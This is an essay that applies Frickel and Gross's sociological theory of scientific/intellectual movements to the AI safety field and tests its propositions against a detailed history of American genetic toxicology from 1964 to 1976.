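# Scientific and intellectual movement theory applied to AI safety

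## The theory of scientific and intellectual movements

The theory of scientific and intellectual movements is a sociological attempt to explain why some new research programmes become established fields while others vanish. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross set it out in 2005 in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, an article in the *American Sociological Review*. By then sociologists had written many case studies of new disciplines, subfields and schools of thought, but few general accounts of how they arise. Frickel and Gross borrowed from research on social movements, which covers collective action such as strikes and civil rights campaigns. They asked under what social conditions a new intellectual movement is likely to emerge, gain followers, win prestige and settle into stable institutions.

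Their cases include failures as well as successes. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, an article about a current campaign to widen the theory of evolution, cites two examples from their text, the success of T.H. Morgan's fruit-fly genetics and the failure of "psychologism" (roughly, the view that logic rests on psychology) in early twentieth-century German philosophy.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about highly general AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned this concern into a technical agenda. It is a candidate for a scientific and intellectual movement because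 it seems to have grown against resistance. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the field began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, though this is a partisan's view. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe overlapping communities that merged and now sustain themselves by recruiting and producing knowledge together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their evidence as showing close-knit networks, shared jargon and some danger of intellectual monoculture. AI safety therefore looks like a movement, but an unusual one. Frickel and Gross mostly had universities in mind, while AI safety's members built much of their intellectual life outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts.

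### What counts as a movement

Frickel and Gross define a scientific/intellectual movement, or SIM, as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or a "project for thought" against resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community. They elaborate this definition with six features, which are summarised in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a 2014 interview by Luke Muehlhauser on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation.

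A SIM has a more or less coherent programme that its core members knowingly pursue, though they may disagree about its content. At least when the movement emerges, the programme also goes against what people in the field expect of each other. People who work on uncontroversial ideas are doing what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, and they don't need a movement. Because the programme is contentious, it is political in the narrow sense that its success would shift posts, money and attention from some people to others. Members of a SIM need not aim to take over the whole field.

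A SIM also depends on organised collective action. In *More than a Scientific Movement* (2018), which applies the theory to chemists, Laura Maxim writes that well-placed networks promote a new idea by supporting publications, finding jobs for participants, organising conferences, helping with grants and arranging special issues of journals. A SIM is temporary. It starts when someone announces its programme and ends when the programme either becomes an institution, such as a subfield or discipline, or disappears. Its aim can be almost anything intellectual, such as studying a neglected topic, introducing a new method or redrawing the border between fields.

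Because of the time limit, a movement that succeeds completely stops being a movement, so whether AI safety will last depends on which of the two endings it is heading for. A reader's notes on the 2005 article, published online as *R5* (2023), give the production and diffusion of ideas as the main goal of a SIM. People in AI safety want to prevent harm, and presumably most of them would count a widely admired theory as a failure if dangerous systems went ahead regardless. The field can still qualify as a SIM, since Maxim found the definition usable for green chemistry, whose founders wanted chemists to do less damage to health and the environment. But Frickel and Gross's measure of success can differ from the members' own.

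### The assumptions underneath

Readers are most likely to dispute the theory's assumption that the same kinds of social cause explain why true and false beliefs are accepted. Frickel and Gross take this from the "strong programme" in the sociology of scientific knowledge. On this view, communities establish and certify the truth of ideas through social processes, and an idea's merit does not by itself explain its success. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the common belief that the best new ideas drive science is "largely mistaken". In his account, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat a challenger. His example was the American argument over climate change. Opponents of climate science organised first and blocked policy, although the scientists had good data and a theory to explain it. The scientists then produced more data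 and also became better organised.

Frickel called new ideas necessary but insufficient, which is milder than claiming that evidence doesn't matter. Researchers can use the theory to study the causes of AI safety's growth without first settling whether advanced AI is dangerous. Calling a field a movement also doesn't discredit it. In *Scientific/Intellectual Movements Remedying Epistemic Injustice*, the philosophers Koskinen and Rolin (2022) argue that some SIMs improve science, using indigenous studies as their example. Scientific practice can wrong people as knowers, and correcting many of these wrongs requires structural change, which a movement can bring about more readily than a well-meaning individual can.

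The remaining assumptions are less provocative. Intellectual fields are products of history and differ in their internal structure, so a movement that does well in one might fail in another. Pressure from the state, industry, religion and social movements affects what happens within a field. The theory can be tested only if researchers can measure, however crudely, the ties among a movement's members, the conditions they work in, and whether the movement succeeded, so it assumes that they can.

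### Four propositions

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions, each qualified by "other things being equal". They are labelled here by subject as grievance, resources, recruitment and framing.

According to the grievance proposition, a SIM is more likely to emerge when people of high intellectual standing have complaints against what they take to be the central tendencies of the day. Anyone who breaks with the mainstream risks their reputation, and Frickel and Gross do not think people do it for prestige alone, without some real irritation or doubt. Many irritated people never start a movement, but eminent people are better placed to do so. Maxim explains that senior figures have more scientific and social capital than their younger colleagues, so they can back a contentious proposal with less risk to their reputations. A much-honoured professor who says the field has lost its way will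 annoy some colleagues, but a doctoral student who says so may not get a job. One of the article's examples is the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to Talcott Parsons, the leading American social theorist of his day, gave rise to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday social life.

According to *R5*, well-connected younger scholars are almost as likely as eminent ones to found a movement, though they have less protection from the pressures of the field. In *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, Daniel Little points to another source of grievance in the article, the sudden arrival of newcomers. Women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that the prevailing wisdom did not fit their experience. These scholars are poor examples of high-status actors, so grievance and eminence seem to have different roles in the theory.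 Little reads grievance as a necessary condition, while eminence only raises the odds of a movement.

"High status" also has to be defined relative to a field, because people can have standing in one field and not in another. If status matters because it gives people a reputation to risk and capital to draw on, the relevant standing must be in the field that the movement criticises. AI safety criticises mainstream machine learning, meaning the community of the large machine-learning conferences, university departments and company laboratories. For this purpose, an insider is someone with recognised standing in that community, so a celebrated physicist or a philosopher with a chair at a great university is an outsider.

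The resources proposition is that a SIM is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, above all money and opportunities to publish. Participants still have to teach, write and apply for grants while they push a programme that their colleagues dislike, and somebody has to coordinate them. Frickel and Gross call what is available to a movement its opportunity structure. According to the notes in *R5*, the resources count relative to the movement's autonomy from them. A natural reading is that a patron who dictates the research gives a movement less opportunity than the amount of money would suggest.

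The opportunity structure has three components. The most concrete is employment. Academic dissenters mostly work in universities, so their prospects depend on the state of higher education. A tight academic labour market breeds dissent, which helps a movement, but its members must eventually get secure posts. The second component is prestige. Frickel and Gross take from the sociologist Randall Collins the idea that an intellectual field has room for only a few positions that command attention at once, so a group that monopolises prestige can endanger its competitors, although one group's gain is not always another's loss. The third is organisational, and includes departments, scholarly associations and the informal networks sometimes called invisible colleges. Here eminent people matter less than scholars of lower standing, who edit journals, run conferences and do the routine research that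 earns the movement credit. Frickel and Gross also conjecture that movements are easier to start in individualistic research cultures and easier to institutionalise in collectivist ones. Later scholars have applied the idea of an opportunity structure outside universities.

The shortest argument, about recruitment, is that a SIM is more likely to succeed the more access it has to what Frickel and Gross call micromobilization contexts. These are local settings in which members have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and, in particular, departments with graduate programmes. According to Little, an advocate who gains a position of influence in one of these settings can then win over others there. Sustained contact probably matters because joining a contentious programme is a career decision, and few people would make one on the basis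 of a single lecture. A student who spends several years in a laboratory learns the movement's methods, finds a problem to work on and sees what becomes of those who joined earlier.

According to the framing proposition, a movement's success depends on participants presenting their ideas in ways that match the concerns of people in the fields they want to win over. One might unsympathetically call this a marketing campaign, as Little remarks. But Frickel and Gross describe framing more specifically, tying it to intellectual identity and dividing it into four dimensions that shape one another.

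The basic dimension is self-concept. Scholars sort themselves and others into types, such as the careful experimenter or the social critic, and try to produce work that suits their type. A movement whose ideas would require careful experimenters to behave like prophets will have trouble recruiting them. The second dimension is the rhetoric of collective identity, in which members debate and restate the ideas that make them a group. Members also construct a historical narrative, with an origin story and founding figures, which gives the movement legitimacy and a place among its neighbours. Finally, they position themselves towards competitors, since anyone proposing a change has to explain why the other proposed changes are worse. Some ways of doing this are riskier than others, and an attack that pleases members may put off the people they hoped to recruit.

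### How a SIM differs from a social movement

Frickel and Gross name four limits to the analogy between SIMs and social movements. SIMs involve far fewer people, and less money and publicity, than a national social movement. Their goals are narrower, and most of the public may never notice whether they succeed. Their members risk their professional reputations, while political activists have risked prison or death. Their leaders tend to have high status in the intellectual world, whereas the leaders of social movements have often come from the middle classes and rarely from the social elite. SIMs therefore use different tactics. A successful SIM relies on what Frickel and Gross call "mundane actions directed at contentious ends", which might mean publishing an edited volume or starting a new graduate course.

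Frickel and Gross also separate movements internal to intellectual life from those with ties to a social movement. According to *R5*, they expect internal movements to have younger leaders and politically connected ones to have older leaders, because older scholars can better withstand the harm to their careers from becoming political. The first expectation is in slight tension with the grievance proposition. The distinction is relevant to AI safety, which *Mind the Gap!* describes as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. By Frickel and Gross's reasoning, senior people should have led a field with that sort of connection.

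Scholars dispute how firm the border is between SIMs and political movements. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* accepts that proponents of a SIM seldom face the threats that political activists face, but argues that the line is blurrier than Frickel and Gross assume. When science regularly comes under public attack, the stakes of promoting a dissident programme within it change. They could also change wherever a scientific dispute becomes a matter of public policy.

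### Turning the propositions into tests

The propositions are statements about likelihood, so each is useful for a single case only if it is paired with an observation that could count for or against it.

| Proposition | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Insiders' complaints on record before the movement had organisations, staff or regular meetings | Outsiders organised the movement, and insiders complained only later |
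| Resources | Growth in members and standing that follows new money, posts or publication outlets | Growth without them, or plentiful resources with no gain in members or standing |
| Recruitment | More recruits from places and periods with sustained contact than from those without it | Most recruits arrived through solitary reading, or numbers grew as fast where no such settings existed |
| Framing | A better reception in the target field after members changed how they presented their ideas | Acceptance with no change in presentation, or well-fitted presentation that moved nobody |

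The grievance test has to require some link between the early complaint and the later organisation, because dates alone can mislead. An eminent insider might have voiced the complaint decades before anyone organised, without the eventual organisers ever hearing of it. The order of events would be right, but the proposition would get little support because the insider's reputation would not have helped the movement.

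Only the grievance proposition concerns how a movement emerges. The other three, on resources, recruitment and framing, concern whether it succeeds. If outsiders founded AI safety and famous computer scientists joined afterwards, the scientists' arrival would count under resources, as a gain in prestige. It would not be evidence for the grievance proposition, however much it helped the movement. A founding by outsiders would have no bearing on the other three propositions.

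Frickel and Gross's question about success combines followers, prestige and institutional stability, but a movement might have one without the others. A field could attract thousands of members and ample funds while the leading figures of the discipline it criticises still thought poorly of it. Frickel and Gross left the question of what lies between total success and total failure for future research.

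Another weakness of the resources and framing tests is that other things rarely stay equal. Money and members attract each other, so only the order in which they arrive can help to tell cause from effect. In the case of framing, new evidence may have persuaded the field, and might have done so however the movement had described itself.

### Objections to the theory

Little objects that the article barely discusses concrete mechanisms, even though Frickel and Gross insist on specifying precisely the mechanisms by which outside conditions shape a SIM. He thinks they offer something closer to a list of facilitating conditions. He likens their approach to Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions, which compared France, Russia and China to find the background conditions that made revolution possible. He contrasts this approach with the view of Charles Tilly, a historian and sociologist of protest,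 that episodes of contention vary too much for general conditions to explain them, and that insight comes from the smaller processes that recur within them. Little also finds the phrase "general theory" too grand for what he would call some generalisations about causes.

The criticism is fair, but it does not refute the theory. Little himself finds the sketch of a mechanism behind each proposition: grievance puts people in a state of readiness, and a sympathiser with influence in a laboratory can recruit the people around her. He also accepts that the article deliberately leaves out how particular institutions work in detail. A case study can supply that detail. His observation that the mechanisms run only between institutions and individuals, in either direction, and never from one institution to another is harder to answer. A foundation can create a research institute, or a legislature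 can create demand for auditors, without first persuading anyone to adopt a research programme. If a field grows in this way, the propositions will describe only part of the process.

At the end of his essay, Little observes that the "social mechanisms" school in sociology, to which he is sympathetic, could be a SIM in the making. Its few practitioners work in a handful of influential centres, are dissatisfied with the received view, and are struggling for resources and prestige. He says much the same of critical realism, a neighbouring school. The remark is good-humoured, but it raises the worry that the definition fits almost any ambitious group of scholars. If so, showing that AI safety meets it establishes very little, and the analysis has to rely mainly on the theory's propositions.

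Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies would remain essential but by design cannot produce general knowledge, because they describe a single instance in detail and reveal little about the broader political and institutional forces at work. He wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, and he wanted to know whether SIMs come in waves, as national protests do. He saw hints of clustering in the 1930s, with social psychology and criminology, and again in the 1970s, when universities set up programmes in women's studies and African American studies. But he had not yet found a systematic way to identify and code SIMs across fields and over long periods. AI safety on its own can therefore neither establish nor overturn the theory. Comparing it with other movements helps somewhat, particularly when the movements differ in who founded and funded them.

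In the same interview, Frickel said that other scholars had tended to add elements to the theory and had not challenged its basic argument. One addition concerned how emotions affect the growth of movements, and another concerned how outside social movements help change universities. Frickel took this as a sign of the theory's health, but a sceptic might suspect that nobody had tried very hard to prove it wrong and that scholars had added an element each time a case didn't fit.

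That suspicion is related to the danger of explaining success in hindsight. Once a field has won, someone looking back will always find an eminent sympathiser, a source of money and a slogan that seems to have resonated. The claim that a frame resonated is especially hard to test, because the usual evidence for it is that the movement succeeded. "Opportunity structure" can likewise be stretched to cover whatever happened to help. Frickel and Gross partly guard against this by using failed movements to check whether the supposed causes of success were present there too. But failed movements leave fewer archives and attract fewer historians, so the comparison is probably lopsided. Defining in advance who counts as an insider and what counts as organisation also helps, as long as the definitions are kept even when they give inconvenient results.

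AI safety has one advantage as a test case because its outcome is still unknown. Nobody can yet interpret its history in light of how it became institutionalized, although hindsight can still distort accounts of how it emerged. An unusual disadvantage is that people in the movement may have used the theory as a guide. In an interview for an AI safety organisation, Frickel described the theory, in applied terms, as something like a recipe for experts who want to change the direction of their field. At least one person in the movement therefore knew of the theory by 2014. Nothing in the interview shows that anyone went on to follow it. If they did, a close fit between the later field and the theory would be weaker evidence about how movements arise among people who have never heard of it.

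## Genetic toxicology in the United States, 1964 to 1976

Genetic toxicology is the study of how chemicals, radiation and other outside agents damage genetic material. It emerged in the United States in the late 1960s, when a small group of geneticists began warning that chemicals they had long used as laboratory tools might be harming the public. By 1976 the field had professional societies, journals, training workshops and a place in federal law. Its founders were established scientists, which makes it a useful baseline for comparison with AI safety.

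*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) reconstructs this history from journal articles, newsletters, congressional transcripts, archives, scientists' personal files, and interviews of one to five hours. Frickel seldom used the interviews as primary evidence, and he checked them against documents or other interviews where he could. The book came out a year before he and Gross published their general theory, so the case presumably helped shape the theory's propositions. If the case fits the theory well, this is therefore weaker support than a good fit with a case neither man had studied, and the places where it fits poorly are more informative.

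### From laboratory tool to public hazard

Geneticists learn what genes do partly by studying mutations, which are rare in nature. In 1927 the American geneticist H. J. Muller announced that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies at many times the natural rate. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and J. M. Robson, working in Edinburgh on a wartime contract, found that mustard gas caused mutations too. Chemicals were cheaper than X-rays, needed little equipment and gave researchers a wider choice of effects, and by the early 1960s laboratories commonly stocked them. Geneticists chose chemicals for what they might reveal about genes, regardless of whether people outside the laboratory ate or breathed them.

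In about 1968 some researchers began choosing chemicals to study because they were known pollutants or possible causes of cancer. The laboratory work was the same as before, but according to Frickel the values behind the choice were different. These researchers worried mainly about inherited damage. Most mutations are recessive, so a mutation in a sperm or egg cell can pass through several generations before it harms anyone, and the standard toxicological tests of the time were not designed to detect it.

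Genetic toxicology then grew quickly. The Environmental Mutagen Society, founded in early 1969, had 87 members that June, 276 in December and 452 by the following summer. Its first scientific meeting drew 268 people. By 1976 scientists in North America, Europe and Asia had set up eight more societies and four new journals. In the subject index of *Mutation Research*, the field's main journal, entries for chemical mutagens rose from 35 in 1968 to 361 in 1972, while entries for radiation rose from 45 to 84. The journal published more volumes in 1972 than in 1968, but entries per volume still rose by 588 percent for chemical mutagens and 24 percent for radiation.

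Frickel also counted what he calls institutionalizing events, such as conferences, workshops and the founding of societies. He found fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, twelve in 1969, and an average of thirteen a year from then until 1976. His count may somewhat exaggerate the jump, because he collected the events partly from newsletters and the Society's newsletter did not exist before 1969. But the publication figures also rose, and better record-keeping is unlikely to account for most of the change.

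### Why the facts were not enough

Genetic toxicologists who wrote their field's history usually attributed its rise to a steady accumulation of facts, better techniques, the leadership of the biologist Alexander Hollaender, and public concern about the environment. In their accounts, several lines of research happened to converge around 1970, just when citizens and officials wanted the result.

Frickel calls this version seriously incomplete. His best argument is that early knowledge and warnings about chemical mutagens led to very little action. Geneticists knew by about 1955 that most mutations are harmful, that most are recessive, and that many chemicals cause them. Joshua Lederberg, a bacterial geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote to Muller in 1950 that chemicals might pose as large a problem as the careless use of radiation. He said much the same publicly in 1955. In 1960 Peter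 Alexander, a radiation biologist in London, complained in *New Scientist* that nobody was searching systematically for mutagenic chemicals.

Two other obvious explanations for the delay are not much better. The first is that geneticists believed that only very poisonous chemicals were dangerous and that the public would rarely encounter them. But papers on the mutagenic effects of caffeine were in print by 1950, and geneticists mostly ignored the pesticide DDT, which government chemists knew to be toxic and widespread. The second is that the study of radiation took up all their attention, but research on chemical mutagens grew throughout the same years, often in the same laboratories.

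At a conference in Princeton in 1960, after a pharmacologist presented caffeine as a possible hazard, the microbiologist Sol Goodgal objected that people had said too much that day based on too few facts. Lederberg answered that nothing would be done unless somebody created a little excitement, at least among scientists. Goodgal had a point, since nobody could say with confidence that a chemical that caused mutations in bacteria would also cause them in human sperm or eggs.

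Nobody could say so in 1968 either, which undermines the insiders' story. Frickel suggests that the inference may even have become weaker in the meantime, as biologists learned how differently species break chemicals down. The field took off with the crucial fact still missing. Frickel accepts that knowledge and tests from the 1960s strengthened the case, so the accumulation of facts may well have been necessary, but it can't explain why the field took off when it did.

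### Insiders with a complaint

The order of events fits the grievance proposition well. Muller and Lederberg were among the most eminent geneticists, and both had complained long before there was a movement to join. But the Society was founded almost two decades after Lederberg's letter, so a grievance held by eminent people was clearly not enough to start a movement.

For much of that time the complainers met polite indifference. Muller lectured to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1962 with little effect. Around 1964 Hollaender approached the Atomic Energy Commission, several universities, a children's hospital, the chemical manufacturers' association and two scientific societies, but none took up the subject. In December 1964 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson wrote to President Johnson's science adviser, warning that harm from non-toxic mutagens could go unnoticed until it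 was serious. The letter reportedly led the National Institutes of Health to convene fifteen scientists in Maine in September 1966. The group's chair, the University of Wisconsin geneticist James Crow, drafted a report. The agency's director twice declined to publish it, and Crow published a revised version in the public-interest journal *Scientist and Citizen* in 1968.

Seven of the fifteen participants became charter members of the Environmental Mutagen Society, which is the kind of link that the grievance test requires.

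Hollaender did most of the organising. He had founded the Biology Division at the federal Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and run it until 1966. He then stayed on as an adviser responsible for symposia and international activities. As Frickel puts it, the laboratory paid him to organise scientists. In 1967 he toured European laboratories to promote the study of chemical mutagens. In September 1968 forty biologists met in Maryland for a round table on the subject and decided to form a society, with Hollaender as its first president.

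The 24 officers and councillors of August 1970 were a narrower group than the members they led.

| Employer | Members, December 1969 | Officers and councillors, August 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, medical schools and teaching hospitals | 119 | 8 |
| Government research institutions | 57 | 13 |
| Private laboratories, non-profit and commercial | 53 | 3 |

Of the 24 core members, five worked at Oak Ridge and 70 percent were between 40 and 55 years old. All the academics among them had tenure, and all but one were full professors. Nearly all the others ran a laboratory, branch or division as well as doing research. Many of the 24 also edited journals or had some control over research money. Frickel concludes from this that activism was fairly safe for them.

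The movement criticised toxicology as well as genetics. Marvin Legator, an FDA scientist and the Society's treasurer, complained in 1970 that toxicologists had handled genetic questions for far too long without geneticists' help. The movement's leaders were insiders in genetics but largely outsiders in toxicology. Some were toxicologists or pharmacologists, but most had made their names in other fields.

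Frickel's own account raises the other complication. Founding the Society took a hasty survey of colleagues, a lawyer, and an endowment of 110 shares of oil company stock that Hollaender got from friends at a foundation. Frickel thinks someone less well placed could almost certainly have done it. Building a field was harder, and Hollaender's contacts in Washington and abroad mattered more there. If that is right, eminence mattered less to the movement's emergence than to its success, whereas Frickel and Gross link it to emergence. The case also provides little evidence about how the grievance arose. Frickel treats it as more or less self-evident that these scientists acted because they saw that genetics could do more to explain what chemicals were doing to people.

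### Scarcity at Oak Ridge

Federal support for basic research fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971 and then stagnated until 1976, while the number of scientists competing for it grew. On a simple reading of the resources proposition, this was a bad time to start a movement.

At Oak Ridge, however, tight budgets helped the field. The laboratory belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for nearly all its research in 1961 and expected that research to concern nuclear energy and radiation. During the 1960s the Commission encouraged its laboratories to diversify, and when budgets tightened from 1969 to 1973 their directors had to find money elsewhere. Environmental health was an obvious source. By 1969 outside agencies and foundations were paying for 14 percent of Oak Ridge's work, most of it on environmental and health questions, while non-nuclear research made up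 less than 1 percent of the work at the other national laboratories. Since 1965 Oak Ridge and the National Cancer Institute had run a joint programme that included exposing mice to cigarette smoke, smog and pesticides. That programme gave chemical mutagenesis its first secure place in the Biology Division's organisation.

New federal bodies created more opportunities for genetic toxicology. One was the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which Frickel dates to 1969. In 1972 it set up a mutagenesis branch under Frederick de Serres, who came from Oak Ridge. The institute's planners had wanted interdisciplinary research, and branch chiefs had unusual freedom to arrange it. De Serres used that freedom to organise joint studies with other agencies and workshops abroad.

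The timing still fits the proposition poorly. Membership had already quintupled by the summer of 1970, and that autumn Heinrich Malling of Oak Ridge told a colleague that there was essentially no money to screen pollutants for mutagenicity. Malling ran the Environmental Mutagen Information Center, which gathered published test results into a computer database. The centre ran on small sums, mostly renewed a year at a time, until the FDA and the environmental health institute made large commitments in 1972. So the first surge of members came before most of the new money. The proposition can still hold if resources include the salaries, laboratories and spare time that people like Hollaender already had, and Frickel and Gross's definition is broad enough to allow this. But those assets had been there for years. The new money seems to explain why the field lasted better than it explains why people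 joined.

Companies gave the Society very little money. Fourteen firms, including Pfizer, Dow, Merck and Procter & Gamble, contributed to its second conference in 1971, and no gift Frickel lists is above $500. He puts the total at roughly $6,000, though the listed gifts add up to $5,650, and that counts Ciba twice. Sums this small could hardly have bought influence over the research. Hollaender's motive for approaching industry was political. He expected companies that took part from the beginning to resist stricter regulation less when it came. Companies, for their part, benefited from learning whether a compound was harmful before they developed it, and a mutagenicity test cost much less than a cancer test.

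Hollaender later recalled that some academics had objected to industry's presence, though Frickel found few signs of a lasting quarrel in the archives. At the end of 1969, 44 of the Society's 276 members worked in industrial laboratories, but none of its leaders in August 1970 worked for a chemical or drug manufacturer. In 1974 the members elected two scientists from commercial firms to executive office.

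The movement gained prestige more easily than money. Several members of the Society also belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, and in 1970 two boards of the Academy's research council gave the movement organisational and financial help. Senators Edmund Muskie and Abraham Ribicoff advocated for it in Congress. People without standing or connections would have received hardly any of this support.

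### Recruiting without departments

Genetic toxicology never acquired its own university departments. Frickel calls it an interdiscipline, a field that deliberately keeps its boundaries open and depends on exchange with other fields. A discipline normally controls departments, which train its students and then hire them. An interdiscipline is more likely to be based in institutes and programmes, to be organised around a problem, and to depend on people whose main loyalty lies elsewhere. Frickel insists that it is not an immature discipline, because its builders want the openness. In December 1969, the Society's members came from 31 kinds of department, including botany, pediatrics, food science and physics-related specialties.

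The Society's openness had limits. In 1970 some of its councillors proposed widening its scope to cover cancer, birth defects and other chronic effects. Others feared that this would dilute the emphasis on genetics, and the council repeatedly postponed the decision. Mutation was the one process that geneticists understood better than any other group concerned with environmental health. They wanted toxicologists to join and learn the methods, but they also wanted the field to stay focused on mutation.

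Without departments, the movement had to train people in other ways. Geneticists and toxicologists seldom studied each other's fields. In the summer of 1970 about twenty senior people from industry and government attended a symposium on mutagenicity testing at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. A three-day conference followed in Washington that autumn, and its organisers expected more than 600 people. In July 1971 the Society and several partners held a three-day workshop at Brown University for specialists and senior technicians, with sessions on four kinds of test. Another workshop took place in Zurich the next year. Legator planned a month-long course with morning lectures, afternoon laboratory work and further evening sessions, but nobody funded it. Shorter courses, usually a week long, ran in several countries instead, and postdoctoral fellowships at the federal laboratories gave fewer people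 much longer training.

These match the micromobilization contexts that Frickel and Gross describe, but it is less clear that they produced the early growth. The Society reached 452 members by the summer of 1970, when the training programme had barely started. By then it had charged only $10 a year, admitted people without a genetics degree, and placed announcements in journals ranging from *Science* to the *Journal of Nutrition*. Many people evidently joined after reading about it. However, the proposition is about people changing their research, which is a much larger commitment than paying $10.

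The evidence is better for the inner circle. Almost half of those at the 1966 meeting in Maine became founders of the Society, although the organisers had presumably invited people who were already interested. Thirteen of the members in December 1969 came from Oak Ridge. Yet these people mostly knew one another through their discipline, their employers and government review committees. Frickel says that ties between teachers and students did not initially hold the core together. Graduate programmes, the setting Frickel and Gross emphasise most, played a small part in the founding.

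### The "genetic emergency"

Crow's 1968 article, "Chemical Risk to Future Generations", gave the movement most of its language. He described two dangers. Weak mutagens could slightly raise the mutation rate across a whole population, whose health would then decline over generations too slowly for anyone to notice. In what he called a "genetic emergency", large numbers of people could be exposed to a chemical that everyone thought harmless before anyone discovered that it was highly mutagenic. He asked for a database of chemicals, better tests, routine screening of new and existing compounds, and a programme to monitor human populations.

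Others adapted the message to their audiences. De Serres told residents of Tennessee about the burden of genetic disease on families and the cost of care. Legator stressed to readers of a genetics journal that mild mutations persist longer in a population than lethal ones. The speakers did not always agree. The human geneticist James Neel told an audience at the National Academy that society might have to accept some rise in mutations for its technology, provided it knew the harm involved. Samuel Epstein, the Society's secretary, told toxicologists in Germany that nobody could calculate the harm to later generations, so the usual weighing of costs and benefits was probably inappropriate. Both arguments implied that somebody should test the chemicals.

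Frickel, borrowing from the sociologist Bruno Latour, calls one technique "frame translation", which means persuading other specialists that they need your methods to reach their own goals. Legator did this in a 1970 essay, where he pointed out that the mould toxin aflatoxin causes mutations, cancers and birth defects. He acknowledged that this did not prove every mutagen causes all three, but the essay gave tumour researchers a reason to talk to geneticists.

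The movement borrowed heavily from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which had alarmed Americans about pesticides and mentioned chemicals that alter genes. Members of the movement described the human gene pool as a fragile inheritance, much as conservationists described wilderness. Frickel proposes eugenics as another source, which may help explain the message's appeal among geneticists. Crow, Lederberg and Neel all had some interest in rescuing a non-racist eugenics from the discredited older kind, and environmental language let geneticists express an old fear of genetic decline in respectable terms. This is plausible, but Frickel infers it mainly from similarities of language and from what these three had written elsewhere.

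Members of the Society gave speeches about catastrophe, but the Society itself kept a sober public image. When an environmental organisation asked for information, Hollaender wanted it understood that the Society would supply facts and take no part in any programme of action. The Society also refused to endorse particular laboratories or tests. It took this stance partly because its tax exemption restricted political activity. The stance also suited how research scientists liked to see themselves, and it made the Society harder to dismiss as a green pressure group. In 1972 a representative of Japan's equivalent society reported that association with left-wing attacks on the government had been a major problem there.

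The closest thing to a test of whether the framing worked is a comparison of Alexander's 1960 article with Crow's 1968 article, which made similar complaints but had very different receptions. Crow's was vivid, came with a programme, and contained passages that other scientists quoted for years. However, Crow had written much of the text in 1966, and the director of the National Institutes of Health had turned it down. Between 1966 and 1970, the institutions around the message probably changed more than the message did. Frickel documents both changes but cannot separate their effects. The message did spread even though its advocates had no data showing that the human mutation rate was rising, which is some evidence that the framing helped.

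### The market that Congress created

In October 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act. According to Frickel, the act included mutagenicity in the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) testing requirements for new chemicals, which created a formal market for genetic toxicologists' expertise. Two years later the EPA issued standard protocols. Private testing laboratories multiplied, and the work changed from a cause into a routine service.

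The activists had helped bring about the law. Epstein took part in drafting the original version in 1970. He and two other members of the Society testified at Senate hearings on chemicals in 1971, and afterwards Ribicoff asked the Society to assess how federal agencies had defended their safety standards. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, cited the lack of data on mutagens when he argued for the bill to sceptical toxicologists.

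Once the law was in force, persuasion mattered less. Chemical companies needed test results, and technicians could produce them, whether or not they shared Crow's fears for future generations. Little found that the general theory leaves out this kind of direct effect of one institution on another. Frickel regards the Act as the beginning of the end for the movement and finds that its activism had largely subsided by the late 1970s, which fits the definition of a SIM as temporary.

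Some of the demand predated the Act, which made it dependable. Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, had developed the best-known test, which involved exposing bacteria to a chemical and looking for mutations. According to Distillations' *The Ames Test* (2024), a podcast episode from the Science History Institute, more than 60 major companies were using it by 1976. Ames had helped by giving his bacterial strains to anyone who asked. Some firms had presumably seen regulation coming, and others may have wanted an early warning about their own products.

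### From inherited damage to cancer

By the 1980s cancer had displaced inherited mutations as the field's main concern. Allen (2005), reviewing the book in a medical journal, describes the change as gradual, with fewer symposia and less testimony about the gene pool while cancer became the more common worry.

The tests made the change easy. The historian Angela Creager told Distillations that in the 1970s a cancer test on mice could take two years and cost a quarter of a million dollars. Laboratories could test at most a few dozen substances at once, out of about 60,000 on the market. Ames's test took two or three days and cost very little. Ames then believed that a chemical had to damage DNA to cause cancer. If so, a cheap test for mutations could identify suspect chemicals for further study. People who worried about cancer therefore had a use for the field's methods even if they had never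 thought about the gene pool.

Inherited damage was much harder to study. Nobody could ethically expose people to suspected mutagens, and tests on mammals were slow and expensive. Three of Crow's four recommendations came about within a decade or so: the database, the better tests and the screening of new chemicals. The fourth, monitoring human populations, bore most directly on whether inherited damage was increasing, but it fell short of what he had hoped for. Crow later wrote that there was still no reliable way to estimate from measured DNA damage how distant generations would fare.

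The shift toward cancer may partly have been goal displacement, in which a movement's original aim is replaced by one that its funders, employers or users value more. Cancer money had supported mutation research at Oak Ridge since 1965, and voters and legislators feared getting cancer themselves. The councillors who resisted a wider scope in 1970 had seen this danger. But Legator and others had partly invited the change by advertising the link with cancer from the start to win allies. The change also had scientific grounds. Around 1970 biologists did not yet generally understand cancer as a genetic disease, and as that view gained acceptance, work on mutations became more relevant to cancer. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

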